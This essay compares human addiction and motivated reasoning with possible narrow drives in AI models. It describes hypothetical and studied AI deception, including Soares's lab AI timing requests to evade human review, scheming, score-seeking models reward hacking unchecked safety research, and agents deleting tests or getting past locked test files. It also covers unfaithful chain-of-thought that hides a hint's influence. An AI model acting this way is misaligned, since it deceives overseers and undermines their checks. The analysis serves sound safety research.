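In 1985 the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon described a much slower route to relapse, through what they called "seemingly irrelevant decisions". *A Cognitive-Behavioral Approach*, a therapy manual from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, explains the idea with a story about Joe, who hasn't used cocaine for several weeks. Driving home one evening when his wife is away, he turns left instead of right to enjoy the scenic route, which takes him past a bar where he used to buy cocaine. The day is hot, so he goes in for a cola. Inside, he reasons that his problem is with cocaine, so a beer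 would be fine. After two beers he runs into a friend who has a gram of cocaine, and he relapses.

The manual has therapists ask their patients when Joe first thought about using cocaine. He may not have thought about it until he met his friend. A faint craving may have made each step toward the bar seem slightly more attractive, although he never considered where the steps led. Or he may have planned the whole evening without being aware of it.

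A slight attraction at each step could have a large effect without any plan. Suppose Joe's relapse depends on four choices (the route, the bar, the beer and the cocaine) and that without a craving he would make each with probability 1/2. He would then relapse on 1/16 of evenings, or about 6%. If a craving raises each probability to 0.7, he relapses on 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of them. That is almost four times as often, and to an observer the relapses would look planned, although he never looks more than one step ahead.

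Blocking the path would help distinguish a plan from a series of nudges. The manual mentions a patient who told himself that he had to go to the bakery, which "happened" to be in a risky part of town. He ended up using cocaine in the area where his former dealer lived. His therapist thought that "I have to" sounded very much like craving. If someone had pointed out a good bakery on a safer street, a man who only wanted bread would have gone there. If the patient had instead found fault with its bread and then remembered shoes he had to collect near the first bakery, his reasoning would have been aimed at getting him into the dealer's neighborhood.

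A person with an addiction is scheming only if he knows what he is after and hides it. In *Clinical Guidelines for Implementing Relapse Prevention Therapy*, Marlatt, Parks and Witkiewitz (2002) are inconsistent about whether a person can covertly plan a relapse. They write that some clients set themselves up for one "perhaps unknowingly", but also that the small decisions leading up to it are "secretly designed" to bring clients closer to temptation. It is hard to see how someone could keep a design secret from himself, and a bias at each step explains the same behavior more simply.

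Some of these decisions provide an excuse as well as an opportunity. Larimer, Palmer and Marlatt (1999), in *Relapse Prevention*, give the example of an abstinent drinker who buys a bottle of liquor in case guests stop by. After drinking it, the buyer can say that nobody could be expected to abstain with liquor in the house. A buyer who intends to drink the bottle and mentions guests so that a spouse won't object is scheming, while one who really expects guests has only made a risky purchase.

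Joe would be scheming if he phoned his wife from the bar and told her he was at home so that he could keep looking for cocaine. Other cases are less clear. The manual's list of common seemingly irrelevant decisions includes keeping past cocaine use secret from one's family. Many people would do this out of shame, but it also means that nobody at home knows what to watch for. A person could start keeping the secret out of shame and continue because it makes using cocaine easier.

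Nobody knows how many relapses happen through such a chain. Joe is a teaching example, and *Maintenance and Relapse Prevention*, a textbook chapter by Moss and Cook, also uses a case study to explain the idea. Real accounts come from people who have relapsed and look back for causes, often with a therapist who expects to find a chain. A man who took the scenic route, drank a cola and went home has no relapse to explain, so his case isn't recorded.

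Marlatt and colleagues say that in many, perhaps most, of the relapses they have studied, the first lapse followed something the client hadn't expected. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* (Hendershot, Witkiewitz and colleagues, 2011) describes a revised model that allows for sudden relapses. In the paper's example, a client is fairly committed to abstinence when a neighbor invites them in for a drink. The client feels awkward about refusing, begins to think a drink might be pleasant, and may lapse without ever having considered such an invitation risky.

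Tests of the original model had mixed results. Larimer and colleagues report that in one large research project, exposure to risky situations did not by itself predict relapse, but how people coped with them predicted it strongly. If people usually relapsed by steering themselves into risky situations, exposure should have been a better predictor. This evidence is only indirect because the project focused on the situations rather than the decisions that led to them.

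### Limits on the drive's control

People with a drug habit plan for it less well than they would if it fully controlled their planning. Loewenstein notes that addicts don't buy in bulk, although this would save time and money for anyone who expected to keep using. They may lack the cash, or know they would use up a month's supply in a week. Either way, they seem to make one short plan after another to get the next dose, which can look like a single long plan to someone who watches for months.

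Addicts' longer-term plans are mostly meant to keep them off the drug. Alcoholics take Antabuse, which makes them very sick if they drink, and a smoker may have one last cigarette before walking into the wilderness without any. Loewenstein doubts that people do such things while they are craving. He sees the same imbalance in people who put the alarm clock across the room. When they do sleep in, they rarely disable it so they can sleep in the next day too. If Dave really plans his thefts days in advance, he doesn't fit this pattern very well.

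Many people also give up drugs without treatment. The sociologist Lee Robins followed up American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam and found that most had stopped after coming home, usually without treatment. Leaving behind the cheap heroin and the surroundings in which they used it may have helped them as much as any decision to quit.

A single attempt to quit usually fails. Hendershot and colleagues put the one-year relapse rate for alcohol and tobacco at 80 to 95%. Many people can still quit eventually. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, someone willing to try ten times would have about a 65% chance of quitting (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

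The best evidence that the drive lacks full control comes from *contingency management*, in which clinics reward patients for staying off drugs. In *Effect of prize-based incentives on outcomes in stimulant abusers*, Petry, Peirce and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 415 users of cocaine or methamphetamine to 12 weeks of usual care, with or without the chance to win prizes. Patients in the prize group who passed a urine test could draw chips, with a 50% chance of winning a prize worth $1 to $100 (NIDA press release, 2005). The prizes cost an average of $203 per patient. Almost 19% of the prize group stayed abstinent for all 12 weeks, compared with almost 5% of the others.

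These figures may exaggerate the effect on drug use. At the end of the trial, 49% of the prize group were still in treatment, compared with 35% of the others, and patients who dropped out could no longer prove they were abstinent. The percentage of samples that tested positive was low in both groups and did not differ between them. The prizes may therefore have worked partly by keeping in treatment people who would have stayed off drugs anyway.

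Even smaller prizes have had an effect. NIDA's *Incentives Reduce Stimulant Abuse During Methadone Maintenance* (2007) describes a trial with 388 patients who used stimulants while taking methadone, a prescribed substitute for heroin. Prizes worth an average of $1.42 a day tripled their chances of going at least four weeks in a row without stimulants.

*Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 74 randomized trials with 10,444 adults. Rewards increased abstinence by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, which means that about 72% of the rewarded patients did better than the average patient without rewards. The effect was 0.70 for stimulants and 0.46 when patients had to give up several drugs at once. It was 0.58 for illicit opioids, but these patients were already taking medication for opioid addiction,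 which would have made abstinence easier. Larger rewards worked better.

A person who cared only about the drug would ignore $1.42 a day, so the patients' other wishes evidently still influenced them at least some of the time. Small rewards may work mainly in cold states, when a patient is deciding where to go and whom to see. For example, Joe might have turned right at the intersection for a prize too small to make him refuse a gram of cocaine in front of him.

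Rewards may also save lives. *Small rewards lead to big wins for saving veterans' lives* (Gavin) reports on a study of 1,481 veterans who received contingency management for stimulant addiction and 1,481 similar veterans who did not. Within a year, 27 of the treated veterans and 46 of the others had died, and the researchers estimated that treated veterans had a 41% lower risk of death. The researchers didn't assign the treatment at random, so the veterans who received it may have been more determined to recover.

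Most patients in the 2005 trial failed to stay abstinent for 12 weeks even with prizes, and the benefit may not outlast the rewards. Only seven of the trials that Bolívar and colleagues reviewed had usable results from after the rewards stopped, and the average effect in those was just 0.02 standard deviations. However, according to a talk summary from AOAAM (2026), an academy of addiction medicine, the benefit does appear to last. If Bolívar and colleagues are right, the rewards temporarily changed what patients did but left the drive mostly unchanged.

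## Arguments for and against expecting the same in AI

Dave's addiction could draw on skills he had learned for other reasons. A narrow drive in an AI model could use planning in the same way only if it had similar access to the model's general abilities. Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable system to allow such access. Others think that a model's apparent goals are mostly collections of habits, with no separate planner for a drive to take over.

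### Harmless habits that combine into deception

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares criticizes a plan he had heard from researchers at major AI companies, which was to train models not to deceive people and hope that this works. Soares thinks the plan could fail even if training suppressed every deceptive thought that developers know how to recognize. The argument has five steps:

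1. General problem-solving habits, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into a more familiar form, help with almost every task. Training strengthens them, and developers can't remove them without crippling the model.
2. A model with these habits applies them to whatever blocks its current objective, including blocks that its developers created on purpose.
3. Sometimes deceiving the developers really would help with that objective. This is a fact about the situation, whatever the model is like.
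4. Training against deception suppresses only the thoughts that the model has learned to classify as deceptive.
5. The model can therefore combine harmless habits into a plan that deceives its developers, although no single step is deceptive.

Soares illustrates this with a story about an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Long instructions cause delays because the staff stop to review them, but training has taught the AI to drop any thought about getting around human review, so it notices only an unexplained delay. Its attempts to understand the delay keep breaking off, so it restates the situation as an abstract puzzle, like the ones it solves in strategy games. The solution is to time its requests so that people check them less carefully. Soares calls the story implausible in its details but expects real systems to follow the same general pattern.

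People can also fail to apply their scruples when they think about an action abstractly. Soares remarks that someone who would never stab a hundred civilians may be willing to drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands. On a smaller scale, the player would not lie to her colleague, but she may well describe half past ten as a better time for everyone.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. The third depends on how developers use the model. Soares considers two remedies. One is to make the third step false by building an AI whose objectives deception would never serve. The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its habits in a deceptive way. Soares thinks developers could do this, but only if they understood the AI's thinking much better than the plan's supporters seem to expect. For example, an AI that finds a task too hard might write a second AI to do it without copying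 over its own inhibitions against deception, and that omission doesn't look like a deceptive thought.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, raised two objections to a draft. He asked why the AI would use such an elaborate method to get around its inhibitions when a much more mundane one might work. Soares agreed this was a fair question. The objection matters because a mundane workaround is more likely to resemble something developers have already trained against. Xu also thought that most people who want non-deceptive AI hope to train models to report their own reasoning faithfully, which goes further than punishing deception. Soares replied that shallow training in honest reporting would fail in the same way, because a model can understand its own reasoning without caring about reporting it.

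Another weakness is that the AI in the story uses all its intelligence for the laboratory work and none for being honest. It treats its inhibition as a fault to repair. A person who values honesty doesn't usually see her conscience as a fault, and she may put ingenuity into finding a plan that misleads nobody. A model with a drive to be honest could likewise use its problem-solving habits to find and remove misleading side effects of its plans. In Nordgren and Chou's smokers, too, one ability seemed to serve both sides of the conflict.

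Greater intelligence need not upset an agent's balance between its task and honesty. Suppose an agent spends a share a of its effort on its task and the rest, 1 − a, on honesty, and values the result at log(a) + log(1 − a). It does best at a = 1/2 however intelligent it is, because the value falls without limit as either share approaches zero.

However, training a model to pursue a concrete result is probably easier than training it to avoid an open-ended class of behaviors such as deception, so the model may acquire a firm goal of achieving the result but only a set of loosely related reflexes against deception. If Byrnes's account of unappealing thoughts applies to models, punishing deception could even make a model less likely to check whether its plans are deceptive. Soares's conclusion therefore depends a good deal on whether training instills honesty as a goal or only as a reflex.

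### Habits without a planner

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether models have goals in the sense this kind of argument requires. An AI with what he calls "clean" goal-directedness has a goal and a separate engine for pursuing goals, so changing the goal immediately redirects the whole engine. In an AI with "messy" goal-directedness, behavior comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and it is hard to separate the goals from the skills and beliefs.

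Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in between. They can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, often reasonably well on the first try. But they do much of what they do without reasoning this way. Someone may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and then reach for one before she notices. A bond trader may do better by instinct than by reasoning about every trade, although the same instincts would mislead her if she traded cryptocurrency.

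Training on a wide variety of tasks favors explicit planning, while a need for speed in a limited range of tasks favors habits. Developers want models that can handle almost anything, which is one of the best reasons to expect a reusable planner. Carlsmith nevertheless expects even somewhat superhuman systems to rely partly on habits, because they too will have limited resources and experience.

If a model's goals and skills are mixed together, an unwanted drive may not be able to use the skills very well. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money but enjoys the work. Bob will probably do the job worse despite his best efforts, because he handles the animals gently and the work horrifies him. Similarly, a model whose skills are full of considerate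 habits might serve a harmful drive badly.

Carlsmith doesn't take this messiness as proof of safety, since people are messy too and still seek power. But it counts against scheming, because scheming takes a lot of planning. A schemer behaves well because it has calculated that good behavior will help it later, and it has to be ready to stop when that changes. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts to some changes in its opponents' play but falls far short of this kind of planning.

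A narrow drive requires much less than scheming does. The programming agent with a drive to make its tests pass only has to use its ordinary planning ability when something prevents them from passing. It doesn't have to work out why it should behave well the rest of the time. The local-habits view is therefore a stronger argument against scheming than against a narrow drive recruiting an agent's planning ability.

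### The dispute over a hidden reasoner

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate planner. They mainly dispute the argument that a model will probably be a schemer because far more possible goals would lead to scheming than to honest behavior.

Critics of the counting argument object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn to add. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Of the functions that fit those 992 answers, vastly more get the other answers wrong than right, yet networks do learn to add. Defenders reply that the argument should give more weight to simpler possibilities, which would explain why networks learn addition and still allow for a simple goal that nobody wanted. *Counting arguments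 in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, rejects the assumption that all unknown goals are equally likely, but accepts that ignorance is a reason to be uncertain about which goals AI systems will develop.

Belrose and Pope's view of goals gives a reason to doubt that a narrow drive would steer a general intelligence in AI. They argue that a planner able to serve any goal is inefficient, because it has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Networks trained as a whole for a task generally perform better than networks assembled from reusable parts. Belrose and Pope therefore expect a model to learn habits that depend on context, and regard its "goal" as a convenient description of the resulting behavior. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

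The point about efficiency isn't conclusive, because evolution also shaped animals as wholes and still produced distinct organs. Training a network as a whole could likewise produce a distinct planner if one were useful for enough tasks.

Belrose and Pope also argue that even a system with an explicit search inside it need not pursue its goal cleverly. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes many plans for operations and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the model proposes more plans, they expect the chosen one to be more like having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate than like blackmailing the hospital's management. This is a good argument against assuming that every search leads to schemes like blackmail, but the cleaning plan would be a case of reward hacking and still a disaster for the hospital.

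Some critics of the idea of a hidden reasoner accept that models can plan, but hold that models learn planning from examples and use it as the examples do. This view offers only limited reassurance, because human writing is full of people who plan cleverly to get a drink, a lover or an inheritance. A model that learned to plan from this writing has seen many examples of general reasoning serving narrow desires.

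Critics once had evidence that models reasoned poorly without writing anything down. A model that had learned "A is B" often couldn't infer that B is A. A model that couldn't make that inference silently seemed unlikely to work out from a secret goal how to behave in training.

Newer models do better, but long chains are still difficult. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt had models answer questions immediately, with no chain of thought. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to work out that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, without writing down either step. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions correctly and 34% of three-step questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse.

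If each further step reduced Gemini's success rate as much as the third did, Gemini would get about 11% of five-step questions right. This is a rough extrapolation, and later models may do better. But a silent plan to get around a safeguard could easily need five steps, and many of them might be unfamiliar. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) reports that models that know both facts needed for a two-step question still fail to combine them silently when the second step falls outside what they trained on. So silent reasoning is least reliable in new situations, which is where a drive would most need a new plan.

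These limits matter much less when a model can write out its steps. For example, it can write down that Tesla died at 86 and then look for element 86. By 2026, models that reason in writing can work through long, unfamiliar programming tasks, so they evidently have something close to a general reasoner. Much of this reasoning is visible in the chain of thought. If a drive can influence what the model writes when the model meets an obstacle, it doesn't need a hidden planner.

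Current abilities therefore support Soares's general point that models can recombine problem-solving habits to suit a new task. They don't establish that an unwanted drive will make use of this ability. An agent could delete a failing test out of habit, without ever reasoning about the deletion. The critics still have a fairly strong case against expecting a long and entirely silent scheme, because when a model plans in writing, its overseers can read the text. But if Soares is right, an overseer who checks that text for deceptive thoughts could still miss a deceptive plan whose steps all look harmless.

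### Wanting only a good score

A narrow drive could do serious damage without any long-term plan. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) describes a model whose motivations are mostly helpful but include a drive to score well. The model couldn't plausibly overpower its developers, but when it does safety research that people can't easily check, this drive makes its work sloppy and full of reward hacking. Developers who rely on that research may then wrongly believe their next system is safe.

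One proposal is to give the model the high score it wants, so that it has less reason to cheat. Redwood Research compares the drive to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but would lead almost anyone to lie or steal if there were no other way to eat. A hungry dog obeys its trainer as long as the trainer controls the food, but it is less helpful than a fed dog when it is out of sight or near a spilled bag of dog food. A model doing research that nobody can check is like the hungry dog out of sight, because it may be able to get its high score without doing the work properly.

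To find out how much would satisfy a model, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward, such as a high score or a donation to charity, and a 99% chance of whatever it most wants that they could easily provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the model was roughly indifferent between the two options. They would then give the model that reward for every task, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control.

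If all of the model's unwanted preferences were this cheap to satisfy, subverting its developers would be worthwhile only if

probability that subversion succeeds > 0.99 × probability that the developers keep their promise

A model that was 90% sure of the promise would need a chance of success above about 89%, while for a model that was only 50% sure, a chance just under 50% would be enough. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on whether the model believes its developers.

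Some of the human evidence is encouraging, since smokers who had just had a cigarette found it easier to wait for a reward. But satisfying one drive leaves the others in place. Methadone relieves the need for heroin, yet the methadone patients in one of the prize trials were still using stimulants. Redwood Research has a similar worry about a model whose main drive is for high scores but which also has a weaker drive for power. Once the main drive is satisfied, the weaker one may determine what the model does. A satisfied model might also make less effort.

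Finding out a model's preferences may be harder still. In the proposal's own tests of a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having any. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. Two trials are too few to show whether the denials were accurate or training had taught the model to make them.

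Satisfying the drive could also help distinguish it from a habit. If a model is sure of a high score and stops tampering with its tests, the drive for a high score was probably behind the tampering. If it continues, habit is the more likely cause. Developers would have to check that the model was still putting as much effort into everything else, because a general drop in effort might also stop the tampering.

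### Five predictions from the human evidence

If narrow drives affect models roughly as they affect people, five things should follow. The local-habits view predicts something different in each case, though some of the differences are larger than others.

1. *A model's justifications grow more strained as its drive conflicts more with its instructions.* People need a presentable case for what they want to believe, as Kunda and the commission experiment suggest, and a good case is harder to find when more of the evidence is against it. A model's excuses should therefore become less and less convincing until it either gives in or acts without an excuse, as Charlie T did when he relapsed. If the behavior is a local habit, the model should offer much the same stock explanation whether the conflict is slight or severe.

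2. *Better reasoners justify better, not less.* Ability did not clearly change the overall size of people's bias in the news quiz, and motivated numeracy has not replicated well. The prediction is therefore only that more capable models will be about as biased and will argue more skillfully, like Schwitzgebel's slave-owner. On the local-habits view, the amount of bias depends on what training happened to reward, and could rise or fall as models improve. Better-written excuses alone wouldn't favor either view, because a more capable model writes everything better.

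3. *A strong drive crowds out other considerations.* If the experiments on hunger and goal shielding are a guide, a model with a strong drive should overlook instructions that have nothing to do with the drive, such as a request to update the documentation. A local habit should displace only the behavior it directly replaces. A fair test would keep the difficulty and length of the task constant, since a model may also forget instructions because it has too much to do.

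4. *A drive leads a model to means that training never taught it.* This is the recruitment of planning. If developers lock the test files, an agent with a drive to pass its tests should look for a way around the lock. An agent that only has a habit of deleting failing tests should try to delete them, fail, and then either repeat the attempt or report that the tests don't pass.

5. *Rewarding accuracy before a model sees the evidence weakens the effect.* The experiments on payment for accuracy and on the timing of the advisers' commission together suggest that an incentive to be accurate should work best if it comes before the evidence, although none of the experiments compared an early incentive with a late one. Kunda's suspicion that accuracy goals can make a strong bias worse points the other way. On the local-habits view, a promised reward for accuracy should help only if training has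 linked such promises to more careful behavior.

The fourth prediction matters most for safety, but it has the thinnest human evidence, which comes largely from clinical cases. In the experiment with rockets and aliens, hunger strengthened habit but not planning, which is roughly what the local-habits view would have predicted.

If an agent finds a new way around a locked file to make its tests pass, that wouldn't prove it has a drive to pass tests. Developers train agents to keep trying when they run into errors, so the agent might treat the lock as one more error and get past it out of general persistence. To rule this out, developers could put a similar lock on something unrelated to the tests and see whether the agent works as hard to get past it. They could also let the tests pass from the start, in which case an agent driven to make them pass should leave the lock alone.

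It is also hard to know which methods are new to a model, since its training text may describe almost any trick that programmers have used. Obstacles invented for the test would help. It would also help to check when the workaround first appears, because training can produce a clever evasion without any planning by the model. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted any that was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves during the test and resumed afterwards. When he made the test harder to recognize, organisms evolved that sped up at random, so some passed.

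None of these organisms could think. Their evasions arose through selection over many generations, and repeated rounds of training could produce a model's habits in the same way. A workaround that first appears within a single task, before any training on that obstacle, is therefore much better evidence that a drive is steering the model's planning.

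## Experiments that give language models human tasks and hints

The simplest way to test a language model for motivated reasoning is to give it the same materials psychologists have given people. Pate, He and colleagues did this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), using four American studies of political opinion from 2013 to 2016 with 8,558 participants in total. They gave ten models from five developers the same information, instructions and questions as the participants, without asking the models to take on an identity.

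In one of these studies, people read about a 2007 energy law and rated how much they supported it. Some were told beforehand that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and their ratings moved toward their party's position. Others were told that they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which should have strengthened their goal of being accurate, but their ratings didn't change. If a model reasoned as people do, its ratings should have moved under the same conditions and in the same direction.

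Pate and colleagues checked this with Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of conditions in a study and asks whether the model and the human participants put them in the same order. If there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

GPT-4o mini averaged 0.24 across the four studies, which would mean that it agreed with people on about 62% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The nine models that answered often enough to be scored averaged between −0.08 and 0.42, and none matched people closely in any study. The highest single score was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law.

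The models were not necessarily weighing the arguments impartially. Two of the studies also asked for ratings of the arguments on each side, and people's support for a policy followed their ratings more closely than any model's did. The models also often declined to answer. Only three of the ten answered enough questions in all four studies, and in the energy study the instructions about motivation affected how often three models declined. If a model declines just when a topic becomes heated, a bias may not show in its remaining answers.

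The main result is what one would expect of a reasoner with nothing at stake, since a warning about justifying one's party affiliation can create a directional goal only in someone who has a party. The replications therefore show that these models, most of them small or fairly old, don't pick up a human motive just from being in the situation that triggers it in people. They provide little evidence about models that already have a drive.

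### Playing a partisan

Other researchers have supplied the missing identity by assigning the model a persona. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) did this with eight models in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. The personas made the models up to 9% less accurate at telling true news headlines from false ones. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate evidence about gun control correctly when the right answer suited their assigned politics. Both figures are maximums, but the second result closely resembles what Kahan and colleagues reported in people.

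The two sets of results are compatible if the bias comes from the persona the model is told to adopt. A model's training text contains many partisans explaining why the other side's statistics are wrong. If a prompt tells the model to answer as one of them, a good imitation will include their mistakes. Without the persona, the model has no partisan to imitate, so it need not show the same bias.

Some effects of personas don't involve a wish. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that a model scored on average 33% lower on reasoning tests when playing a physically disabled person than when playing an able-bodied person. Disabled people don't want to get such questions wrong, so the model was probably acting on a learned stereotype. The lower accuracy on headlines could have a similar cause. The gun-control result is better evidence of something like motivated reasoning, because the errors depended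 on which answer suited the persona.

A model may also adapt to the politics of the text it is given. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested models with narratives that signaled a political identity, a political opinion or both. When both signals were present, almost every model moved toward the narrative's side, though the second signal added little to the effect of the first. When the two conflicted, some models followed the identity over the stated opinion. So a model can give a partisan answer by inferring what suits the context, even if nobody has told it to be a partisan.

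The role explanation doesn't explain every result. In one of their studies, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, Pate and colleagues gave some models a demographically representative set of personas, and the human pattern still didn't appear. Perhaps a list of demographic traits is a weaker cue than a political identity, or perhaps fewer people have written about nanotubes as partisans. Nobody has run the obvious test, which is to compare the two kinds of persona on the same task.

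People's own motivated reasoning may also be partly a learned role. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models a person's thinking as the completion of familiar patterns. In its version of the gun-control experiment, someone whose identity is tied to gun control starts to calculate the ratios correctly and sees that they favor the other side. An unspoken norm attached to that identity then steers the rest of the reasoning toward a way of dismissing the result. If this is right, the partisan and the model playing one differ less in how they reason than in how easily they can stop, since a developer can remove the model's politics by deleting a line from the prompt.

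While that line is there, the persona may work as a triggered drive. But unlike the programming agent's drive to make tests pass, it doesn't carry over from one job to the next.

### A question with a suggested answer

Most experiments on biased reasoning in models use a simpler design. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint, such as that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researcher reads the chain of thought to see whether the model mentions the professor. Often it doesn't, and instead argues for B on the merits.

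The hint usually points to a wrong answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) explains that a model given a correct hint might have known the answer anyway.

The design resembles the experiment with financial advisers and their commission, except that a professor's opinion is evidence about the answer, while a commission has no bearing on which investment is better. An unsure student would be sensible to defer to the professor, so a changed answer doesn't have to come from wanting that answer to be true. But an argument for the new answer that doesn't mention the professor's opinion looks like rationalization.

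Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints switched 20% to 45% of answers to the suggested one, depending on the model. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. This rate was almost unrelated to model size.

The models acknowledged 79% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 54% of the professor's opinions and 36% of the reminders of an answer they had supposedly given before. A model that was deliberately hiding what influenced it would have had more reason to hide the answer key than the professor's opinion. The omissions look more like those of a person who goes along with someone and doesn't notice it or doesn't think it worth mentioning.

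These percentages depend heavily on the method. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, partly because the hints were probably more explicit. A second scoring method, which started with a search for key phrases, raised Young's rate for the professor's opinion from 54% to 97%. A model can mention the professor in its chain of thought without acknowledging that its answer depends on the professor's view.

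Someone who reads only a model's final answer would usually not learn that a hint had changed it. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87% of their reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young sees this gap as suppression, though a short final answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Whether silence proves rationalization

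Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can be incomplete without being false. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of internal steps, and any readable summary must omit most of them.

They tested this on small models in several ways. In one test, they took reasoning that didn't mention the hint and replaced it with three dots. The answer then changed more than 20% of the time in many of the settings, and 60% of the time in one, so at least some of the reasoning had affected the answer. They also found that a hint can change an answer partly through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

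In another test, Zaman and Srivastava let the models answer the same question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts by Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model leaves the hint out for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would also reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and its explanations would still be a poor guide to its reasons. For hints hidden in formatting or labels, extra attempts made little difference.

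Their strongest finding is that hints change a model's answer through its reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that a model always settles on its answer first and then adds reasoning to justify it. The finding is still compatible with motivated reasoning, because in Kunda's theory the biased reasoning also leads to the belief.

Models, like people, are also easier to sway when the answer is less clear. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when the model's initial belief was weak. This fits Kunda's limit, but a reasoner with no wishes would also defer to an expert mostly when it was unsure.

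### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

If a model often decides on the hinted answer before it starts to reason, its internal activity might show this. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looked for such signs with *probes*, classifiers trained to read one particular fact from a model's internal activity.

They used three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B, and questions from four collections: MMLU (general knowledge), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. The hint was an expert's opinion, a label marking one choice as correct, or an answer inserted as if the model had already given it. For every question, they suggested each possible answer in turn.

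Mirtaheri and Belkin compared the models' answers with and without the hint and sorted the responses into three kinds. A response was *motivated* if the model switched to the suggested answer, *resistant* if it kept its own, and *aligned* if it would have chosen the suggested answer anyway. The models resisted most on algebra and switched much more often on common-sense questions.

The inserted answer was the most effective hint, which isn't very surprising given the prompt that followed. The researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning and then give a final answer, so a model that defends the inserted answer is partly doing what the user asked.

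The probes read each model's activity after it had processed the question but before it wrote any reasoning. They separated motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC of 65 to 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated response higher than a randomly chosen response of another kind, so guessing would give 50%. For expert and label hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin had removed the responses that mentioned the hint.

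They then gave the probes only motivated and aligned responses, which look alike from outside because both end at the suggested answer. Probes that read the activity before any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. Those that read it at the end did better than GPT-5 nano.

Other probes predicted which answer the hint had suggested. When Qwen answered MMLU questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, the best probes were right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer. But such probes also worked when the model went on to reject the hint, so detecting the hint inside the model doesn't show that the model followed it.

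The early predictions don't establish that the model had already chosen its answer. The probe may detect that the model is uncertain, or that it leans toward an answer other than the hinted one. Either would help predict a switch, just as a teacher can predict which pupils will copy from a neighbor before they decide to. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes use and whether those features cause the switch. To settle this, researchers would have to change the activity the probes read and see whether the answer changes.

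### Working backward from an answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one case in which researchers did make such changes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, and then multiplying the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. (The cosine is really about 0.76.)

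The researchers traced which internal signals contributed to the 0.8 and found that the model had combined the user's 4 with the upcoming multiplication by 5 to work out the earlier step. When they suppressed the signals for 4 and 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. If the user suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning led to that one instead. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root and gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

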